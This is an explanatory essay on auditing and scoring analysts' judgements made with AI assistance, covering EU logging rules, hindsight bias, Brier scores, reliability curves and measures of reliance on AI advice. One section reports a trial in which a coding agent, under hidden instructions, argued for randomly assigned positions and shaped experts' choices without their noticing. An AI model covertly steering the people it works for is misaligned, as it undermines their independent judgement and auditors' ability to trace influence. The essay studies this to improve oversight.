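The record-keeping rules in the EU's AI Act mainly cover machine logs. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The requirements are most specific for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. The log must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. It need not show what the verifiers looked at, or whether the second verifier already knew the first one's answer.

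Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and Article 26 puts the same duty on organisations that use the systems, unless other laws, particularly on data protection, provide otherwise. Article 26 also requires police who search recorded footage for a face to document each use in the case file. These duties start when the Act's rules on human oversight do, in December 2027 or August 2028 depending on the system. They also have the same gaps as those rules, so they probably won't cover the hospital's tool.

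The effects of a mistake can last much longer than six months. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in an American jail after a false facial recognition match. European rules don't apply in the United States, but a police force that kept its logs for only six months would have deleted them long before his release. The one-year minimum in the American intelligence rules would also have been too short. An organisation should keep a record for as long as somebody could still suffer from the decision or challenge it.

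### Reasons written afterwards

An analyst who fills in the record after learning the outcome will probably misremember their original estimates of likelihood. In *I Knew It Would Happen* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various events during President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union, and later to recall those estimates. When students believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had. At the hospital, an analyst who writes up the case after the disk examination has found an intruder may sincerely remember being 85 per cent sure, even if they were less sure at the time.

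People are also poor judges of what influenced them. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The agents' valuations followed those prices as closely as the students' did. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, but most of the agents denied it and credited the property's features and their own professional judgement.

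Anthropic has tested whether the same thing happens when experts work with AI. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, and Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) both describe a randomised trial with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the use of statistics to estimate what effect something had. Participants used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to analyse an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative, then recommended whether to extend or end it.

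Along the way, participants made four choices that each had two defensible answers, such as whether to measure the harvest per hectare or per dollar spent. Without their knowledge, a coin flip decided which answer a participant's agent would favour for each choice and for the final recommendation. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, not to falsify data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

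On the four analytical choices, participants sided with the agent 86 per cent of the time. This figure overstates the agent's influence, because a coin flip set the agent's side and someone who ignored the agent would still have matched it half the time. If nobody chose an option because the agent opposed it, the agent determined about 72 per cent of the choices, and half of the remaining 28 per cent matched its side by luck. The agent's push on the final recommendation had a smaller effect of 17 points, which could have been due to chance.

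Afterwards, participants correctly recalled most of what they had chosen, and over half felt that the recommendation was more theirs than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer.

Following the agent was reasonable here, because both answers were defensible and a good argument is a legitimate reason for a choice, whoever suggested it. But an auditor would read expert reasons with no sign of where they came from. If three analysts used the same agent and all chose the same method, their records would look like three independent opinions.

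The trial was small, the task was fictional, and nobody was going to act on the recommendations. KIberblick also notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had begun. Still, the 72-point effect is far too large to attribute to chance. Turner (2026) concludes in *AI advice and expert judgment* that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. Turner suggests instructing the agent to state its choices and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently, which would also leave a record in the saved session.

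An organisation can measure the influence directly by copying the trial's method. The hospital could hide its assistant's recommendation on a random tenth of low-risk flags. If analysts advise isolation for 40 per cent of flags when they see the recommendations and 25 per cent when they don't, the recommendations raise that share by 15 points, whatever the analysts write in their records. With about 12 hidden recommendations a month, measuring an effect of that size reliably would take most of a year.

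### Ticked boxes, vague wording and unmentioned AI

A record can also be complete but false. Shauna Levy and colleagues watched 142 operations on children for *Implementing a Surgical Checklist* (2012). The hospital's data recorded the safety checklist as completed before the first incision every time, but the observers saw no operation in which staff carried out every item. A box marked "firewall log checked" also makes it easy to record a check that nobody did, especially if the software ticks it by default. It is better to ask how many unexplained connections the analyst found and to which addresses, because nobody can answer that honestly without searching the log.

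Analysts who expect criticism may write "compromise cannot be excluded", which no later discovery can contradict. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed experiments on how people think when they will have to justify themselves. People were most self-critical when they knew before forming a view that they would have to explain their reasoning to a well-informed audience whose opinion they didn't know. When they had already committed to a position, they mostly looked for ways to defend it. An analyst should therefore fill in the likelihoods during the investigation, and a supervisor who reviews the record should not reveal a preferred answer beforehand.

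Some people deliberately don't disclose that they used AI. Reporters to the curl project soon stopped admitting to it, and the experiment with course advisers suggests that experts may lose trust when an AI catches their mistakes. Records of AI use should therefore come from the system's log. If the log shows a chatbot session at 3.12 that the analyst's notes don't mention, the auditor can ask about that session.

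### The proposals in the CIA's journal

An essay in the June 2026 extracts of the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* argues that current policy is inadequate for questions such as how to audit AI's influence on analysis. It proposes that analysts distinguish AI's contributions from their own and describe the prompts they used. Agencies would keep audit logs, add validation steps and hold reviews when AI-derived judgements lead to mistakes. The essay also calls for formal ways to dissent, the use of several AI models, and training in how AI fails. These are one researcher's views, not CIA policy.

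The proposal to separate AI's contributions from the analyst's would extend the idea behind Standard 206-01 beyond open sources. It would work well for a paragraph pasted in from a chatbot, but much less well for the essay's main concern, AI's influence on how analysts frame a problem before they reach any conclusion. An analyst in the position of Anthropic's participants would mark the pasted paragraph but overlook an argument that came from the AI. An auditor with the saved session could compare it with the analyst's text and see where the argument first appeared.

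Reviewing only judgements that led to mistakes would also miss poor reasoning that happened to turn out well. If the hospital's analyst had isolated the server because of the 90 per cent score alone, and there had been an intruder, nobody would have had a reason to review the decision. Reviewers should include a random sample of other cases, including flags that analysts closed.

### Time, secrecy and blame

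Keeping records leaves analysts less time for checking. An analyst with six hours for review and 15 minutes for each flag can check 24 flags in a shift. If each record takes five minutes, the analyst can check only 18. If software fills in everything it can and the analyst needs only one minute per record, the analyst can check 22. The hospital could require the full record whenever somebody acts on a flag, and only a likelihood and a one-line reason when an analyst closes a flag. Keeping no record of closed flags would save more time, but it would leave no evidence about intruders that analysts wrongly dismissed.

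Secrecy limits who can use the records. A file of analysts' prompts would show a foreign spy what an intelligence service is watching and what it doesn't know. Directive 206 requires agencies to remove the sources from reports they release to the public, so outsiders have to rely on inspectors with security clearance. An agency can still let outsiders detect later tampering by calculating a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text, and depositing it with an outside body the same day. An inspector who sees the record years later can recalculate the hash and compare it with the deposited one. A match shows that nobody has changed the record since, though not that it was true when the analyst wrote it. At the hospital, the same method would show if an intruder had edited the file.

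The hospital's record also contains personal information. The employee whose account was used may have done nothing wrong, and the transferred files may include patients' scans. The analyst can cite the relevant log entries without copying them, and the hospital can restrict who may open those entries. Deleting names early would protect the employee from gossip, but it could also remove the evidence that clears them.

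The most serious risk is that an organisation will use the records to blame whoever is easiest to identify. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, largely because an accounting system called Horizon showed money missing from their branches. In 2019 a High Court judge found that faults in the system could create such shortfalls, and that staff at its supplier, Fujitsu, could change branch accounts remotely without the branch knowing. Many of the accused could not get the fuller logs that might have helped them. Anyone identified in a record should be able to read it, add to it and see the machine logs behind it.

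American aviation reduces pilots' fear of punishment so that others can learn from their mistakes. Pilots who report their own unintentional violations to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, and NASA removes identifying details before sharing the reports. The hospital could likewise remove names when studying errors across many cases, and restore them only if there is evidence that someone falsified a record or neglected a check. The record should also name the people who chose the tool, set the 40 per cent threshold and decided how many analysts would work that night, because the analyst at the desk controlled none of these decisions.

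## Scoring judgements against outcomes

The disk examination on 17 December should show whether an intruder controlled the hospital's server, but not whether 63 per cent was the right likelihood to give. A well-calibrated analyst who says 63 per cent will find no intruder in about 37 of every 100 such cases. To judge the analyst, the hospital needs many claims with known outcomes and a way to combine them.

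### The Brier score

The most common way is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false:

Brier score = (1 / N) × Σ (stated probability − outcome)².

Lower scores are better. A perfect score is 0, and saying 50 per cent every time scores 0.25. Suppose three analysts judge the same ten claims, of which six are true.

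| Probabilities given | Calculation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% to every claim | (6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.9²) / 10 | 0.33 |
| 60% to every claim | (6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²) / 10 | 0.24 |
| 80% to the true claims, 30% to the false ones | (6 × 0.2² + 4 × 0.3²) / 10 | 0.06 |

The analyst who said 60 per cent every time is perfectly calibrated, but those judgements don't help anyone choose which claims to act on, just as it didn't help when the tool rated every ship at 10 per cent. The analyst who said 80 or 30 per cent is less well calibrated, because all of the 80 per cent claims were true and none of the 30 per cent claims were, but still has by far the best score.

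Splitting the score into three parts explains the difference:

Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + calibration error.

The score is uncertainty minus discrimination plus calibration error. Uncertainty is b × (1 − b), where b is the share of all claims that are true. Here b is 0.6, so uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for every analyst. Calibration error is the average squared gap between the probability given to each claim and the share of claims given that probability that proved true. Discrimination is the average squared gap between that share and b. An analyst who gives every claim 90 per cent scores 0.24 − 0 + 0.09 = 0.33, and one who gives every claim 60 per cent scores 0.24 − 0 + 0 = 0.24. An analyst who gives the true claims 80 per cent and the false ones 30 per cent scores 0.24 − 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.06.

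Since uncertainty depends on the base rate, scores from different kinds of work aren't comparable. An analyst who gave every one of the hospital's flags a 16 per cent likelihood would score 0.13 without looking at any of them. One who searched the firewall log for each flag, and said 63 per cent or 2 per cent depending on the result, could expect to score about 0.07. The hospital should compare its analysts' scores with 0.13, or with their colleagues' scores on the same flags.

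Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome gives analysts a reason to state their actual confidence. Lower scores are better, and an analyst who believes a claim is 63 per cent likely can expect a score of 0.23 by saying 63, 0.25 by saying 50 and 0.31 by saying 90. If the gap were not squared, the same analyst would get the best expected score by saying 100.

The Brier score ignores the costs of a decision. It penalises a missed intruder and a false alarm equally, and it rewards an analyst for moving from 80 to 90 per cent on a real intrusion, even though the hospital would isolate the server either way. The hospital should also total the cost of its decisions, counting 4 units for each needless isolation and 6 for each missed intruder.

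### Reliability curves

A reliability curve shows which of a person's stated probabilities are too high or too low. It plots the stated probability along the bottom and the share of claims that proved true up the side, so perfect calibration lies on the diagonal. If an analyst's 90 per cent claims come true only 70 per cent of the time, that point falls below the diagonal and the analyst is overconfident there. An underconfident analyst's curve is steeper than the diagonal because, for example, claims at 75 per cent come true 90 per cent of the time and claims at 25 per cent come true only 10 per cent of the time. The expected calibration error used for AI systems summarises the distances between the curve and the diagonal in one number.

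Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, plotted such curves for 494,552 forecasts about world events. The forecasts came from 2,860 volunteers in a three-year tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The curve stayed close to the diagonal until the very top. Forecasts made with 95 per cent confidence came true 90 per cent of the time, but those made with complete certainty came true only 84 per cent of the time. An average across all forecasts would not have shown this, because only 7.8 per cent were made with certainty.

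A calibration curve should show the number of claims behind each point. If 14 of an analyst's 20 claims at 80 per cent prove true, the point falls at 70 per cent, but 20 claims are too few to show overconfidence. The analyst who said 60 per cent to everything has a single point exactly on the diagonal, which looks perfect if the reader doesn't notice that there are no others.

### Scoring what people do with AI advice

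An analyst can give sensible probabilities and still follow an AI at the wrong times, so reliance needs to be scored separately. Asking people how much they rely on the AI is a poor substitute for scoring what they do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of their reliance accounted for only 18 per cent of the variation in how often they followed the AI's advice.

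A person can follow right advice, reject right advice, follow wrong advice or reject wrong advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, count these outcomes only where the person answered first and the AI then disagreed. When the two agree, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgement. They then calculate two ratios:

- **relative AI reliance**: of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer;
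- **relative self-reliance**: of the cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

Schemmer and colleagues tested the ratios on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with AI advice that was wrong half the time. Without explanations, relative AI reliance was 30 per cent and relative self-reliance was 72 per cent. When the AI highlighted the words behind its advice, relative AI reliance rose to 39 per cent and relative self-reliance fell to 69 per cent. The rise was at the edge of statistical significance, and the fall could have been due to chance.

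Both ratios are necessary because a change can improve one and worsen the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples made people more likely to accept right advice than explanations that pointed to features of the case. But examples also made people worse at resisting wrong advice than no explanation did. A single overall figure can hide differences between the two ratios. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 percentage points, but people overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (38 per cent of the time) than without them (40 per cent).

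#### Separating poor use of advice from poor information

The two ratios score each decision by its outcome, which the analyst couldn't know at the time. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) instead compares people's performance with the best anyone could achieve using the same information.

For example, the hospital's analyst gives a verdict on 100 flags before seeing an assistant's recommendations, and the two disagree on 40. The assistant is right on 30 of these and the analyst on 10. The analyst switches to the assistant's answer on 16 of the 30 flags where the assistant is right, so relative AI reliance is 16/30, or 53 per cent. The analyst keeps the original verdict on 6 of the 10 flags where the assistant is wrong, so relative self-reliance is 6/10, or 60 per cent.

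Now suppose that 10 of the 40 flags concern medical scanners. The assistant is right on only 3 of those, but on 27 of the other 30. The best rule is to follow the assistant except on scanners.

| How to settle the 40 disagreements | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Always keep the analyst's verdict | 10 |
| Always follow the assistant | 30 |
| Follow the assistant except on scanners | 34 |
| Follow the assistant only 20 times, never on scanners | 26 |
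| What the analyst did | 22 |

The analyst made 18 mistakes. Six were unavoidable with the information available, since even the best rule gets only 34 right. Another eight (34 − 26) came from following the assistant 20 times instead of 30, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. The last four (26 − 22) came from following it on the wrong flags, which they call discrimination loss. They state both losses relative to the most that combining the analyst and the assistant could add, which here is 4 right answers (34 − 30).

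Each kind of mistake has a different remedy. Better evidence, such as the backup schedule, could prevent some of the six mistakes. Showing the analyst the assistant's record could reduce the eight, and labelling every scanner could reduce the four. The two ratios can't separate these causes, and even the best rule would score only 90 per cent on one and 70 per cent on the other. The method works with any measure of how good a decision was, so the hospital could also count costs instead of mistakes.

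Researchers who ran an experiment on law-school admission questions suspected that people relied too much on the AI when it explained its answers. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the experiment and found that people did follow the AI too often, but that this worsened their performance only a little. Following it on the wrong questions worsened it far more, so a general warning about AI would hardly have helped. In a study of predictions about re-arrest, people who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's followed it at closer to the ideal rate, but were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it.

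The method has practical limits. It assumes that the person chooses between their own answer and the AI's, and it needs a record of the person's first judgement. The best possible result is also hard to estimate when almost every case is unique, as with long documents.

Researchers have not settled on one measure. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, of which 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 over-reliance and only 8 under-reliance. Ten used relative AI reliance and nine used relative self-reliance. The definitions also conflict. When the person and the AI give the same wrong answer, one common approach counts it as over-reliance, but Schemmer and colleagues exclude it. Twenty of the experiments used people without relevant expertise, and few tracked how reliance changes over time.

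Raees and Papangelis add that most measures assume a fixed right answer and a choice between accepting and rejecting, assumptions that rarely fit a chatbot's long report. An analyst can come closer to meeting them by scoring each factual claim in the report separately.

### What scoring has found about intelligence analysts

The best-known evidence is *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014), which scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts covering the Middle East and Africa made between 2005 and 2011. In internal drafts, the analysts had given their forecasts numerical probabilities, such as a 1 in 10 chance that a country would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Two experts from outside the analysts' division later determined what had happened.

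The average Brier score was 0.074. Forecasting the base rate for every event would have scored 0.24, as in the example of the ten claims, so the analysts had removed most of the uncertainty. They were on the right side of 50 per cent in 94 per cent of forecasts. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at distinguishing events that happened from events that didn't.

The analysts' main fault was underconfidence, especially on difficult questions and those that mattered more to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes suggest that analysts were cautious because they had to defend their forecasts to sceptical managers and readers. Replacing each probability with a more extreme one, such as 75 per cent with 90, cut the typical calibration gap from 12.7 to 4.6 points. But Mandel and Barnes fitted and tested this correction on the same forecasts, and it also turned 90 per cent into 100, which would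 be reckless to tell a minister. Readers who already adjust for an agency's caution would need to know about the change, or they would adjust forecasts that had already been corrected.

Mandel and Barnes scored only 39 per cent of the 3,881 judgements in the analysts' reports. They left out forecasts with vague wording or unclear outcomes, although the average score stayed below 0.10 when they made rough allowances for each group. They also left out all explanatory judgements, such as those about the probable cause of a past event, which made up a quarter of the total. Deciding whether an intruder controls a server, or what a ship is carrying, is closer to an explanatory judgement than to a forecast. The study also doesn't show how well the analysts would have judged an AI's claims.

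Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, later studied forecasts that analysts had expressed in words instead of numbers. They collected 3,622 forecasts but could translate only 2,013 into probabilities. Those 2,013 were again accurate and underconfident. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, found that accuracy falls substantially if readers interpret the words for themselves. They also report that most intelligence organisations don't track their accuracy.

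Vague wording also complicates comparisons between methods. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) compared 99 forecasts from American intelligence reports with an internal prediction market, in which staff bet on events and the prices serve as probabilities. The market was more accurate, but other analysts had to guess the intended probabilities from the reports' wording, so some of the reports' errors may have come from those guesses.

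### Whether training and feedback help

Training can improve calibration, at least among motivated volunteers. Moore and colleagues randomly assigned some forecasters to an hour of online training in base rates, averaging several opinions, simple statistical models and common biases. The training included a quiz in which people rated their confidence and then saw how they had done. Among people working alone, overconfidence, the gap between average confidence and the share of correct forecasts, was 4.3 points without training and 2.0 with it. Among people who shared information in online teams, the figures were 2.8 and 0.7.

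The benefit of training lasted through each forecasting year of about nine months, but in two earlier laboratory studies it had faded and carried over poorly to other tasks. Training worked mostly by lowering people's confidence and made their forecasts only slightly more accurate, while teamwork improved accuracy more. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), an article on the first two years of the tournament, also lists training and teamwork among the main predictors of accuracy, along with cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness.

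There is less evidence that feedback alone helps. Every forecaster in the tournament received regular Brier scores, so the experiment can't isolate their effect. People with two or three years of experience were no better calibrated than those with one. Forecasters who rated themselves experts on a question weren't better calibrated either.

An organisation should find out whether its analysts are overconfident or underconfident before it trains them. A course that warns against overconfidence could have made the Canadian analysts' calibration worse. Every few months, the hospital could give each analyst a reliability curve and the flags that produced its worst points, so that the analyst can see which assumptions failed.

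### Finding the outcomes nobody sees

All these scores depend on outcomes, and organisations often learn only the outcomes of cases they acted on. In a typical month, the hospital's firewall log supports about 27 of the 119 flags, and analysts close the other 92. If technicians examine only the servers they isolate, nobody finds out about the roughly two real intrusions among the closed flags. Counting every closed flag as a correct rejection would then give the analysts a perfect score on those 92 flags.

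The hospital also could not tell whether intruders were erasing their traces from the log. If they were, 10 per cent of the closed flags could be real intrusions without any mistake appearing in the records.

The remedy is to examine a random sample of closed flags as thoroughly as if they had led to action. A one-in-ten sample would cover about 110 of the 1,100 flags the hospital closes in a year. Each intrusion found in the sample would represent ten, so finding two would suggest about 20 missed intrusions. The true number could be anywhere from 2 to about 70, a wide range that still rules out a 10 per cent miss rate. If the sample contained none, the rule of three would put the rate below about 3 per cent.

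The hospital can get more from the same effort by examining every closed flag that the analyst gave at least a 5 per cent likelihood, and one in ten of the rest. Each intruder found among the rest then counts as ten. Software should choose the sample after the analyst has closed the flags, so that the analyst can't take extra care over the ones it picks. The examiner shouldn't know the analyst's likelihood or rely on the log the analyst used, or the audit may repeat the original mistake.

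Intrusions are too rare for random sampling to find them among events the tool never flagged, so the hospital still needs staged intrusions and targeted searches there. Intrusions discovered in other ways can prove that the tool misses some attacks, but they can't be used to estimate the miss rate because they over-represent intruders who were careless or did visible damage.

Sometimes acting on a judgement changes the outcome. If an analyst warns a hospital that criminals will attack on Friday and the hospital blocks their access on Thursday, the forecast will look wrong. Claims about the present, such as "an intruder controls this server now", avoid this problem as long as someone preserves the evidence. Wiping the server would destroy that evidence, and a missile strike on a suspected weapons store would destroy the evidence of what was inside. For some claims, reviewers never learn the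 truth and can assess only the grounds for the claim and how it was checked.

### Few cases, new models and cautious analysts

Most analysts produce too few resolved claims for a precise score. The Canadian forecasts average about 15 per analyst per year. If a perfectly calibrated analyst gives 25 claims a likelihood of 63 per cent, luck alone can easily put their Brier score between 0.18 and 0.28. Reliance ratios rest on even fewer cases because they use only disagreements. The 6 out of 10 in the hospital example is compatible with a true rate from 26 to 88 per cent. Such figures are too imprecise for ranking people. Managers can instead pool a team's results, or have every analyst judge the same old cases without knowing the outcomes.

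A model update makes part of the record obsolete. The analysts' first judgements still count, but the tool's record and the reliance ratios describe a version that is no longer in use. Besides rerunning old cases on the new version, the hospital can give the old record less weight instead of discarding it. Suppose 10 of the new version's first 20 flags are real. Counting the old version's 19 real flags out of 119 at a quarter of their weight gives

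(10 + 4.75) / (20 + 29.75) ≈ 30 per cent.

The new flags alone would give an estimate of 50 per cent, which is enough to isolate a server without a further check. The quarter is a judgement about how similar the versions are, and it should shrink as new results arrive.

People may also change their answers to protect their scores. The Brier score rewards honesty on average, but a manager who demands an explanation for every claim that scores worse than 0.25 removes that incentive. An analyst who honestly says 63 per cent will exceed that limit 37 per cent of the time, while one who always says 50 per cent never will. Prizes for first place encourage exaggerated confidence instead, because a few bold guesses that happen to come true can beat steady good judgement. Moore and colleagues think that some of their forecasters' premature certainty came from such gambling.

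Analysts can also avoid difficult cases or use wording that nobody can score. The tournament gave anyone who skipped a question the median score of the others in their group, which discouraged people from skipping only the hard ones. The hospital could instead assign flags at random, require a number for each one, and report how many judgements it couldn't score. It should use individual scores for training, not for decisions about pay.
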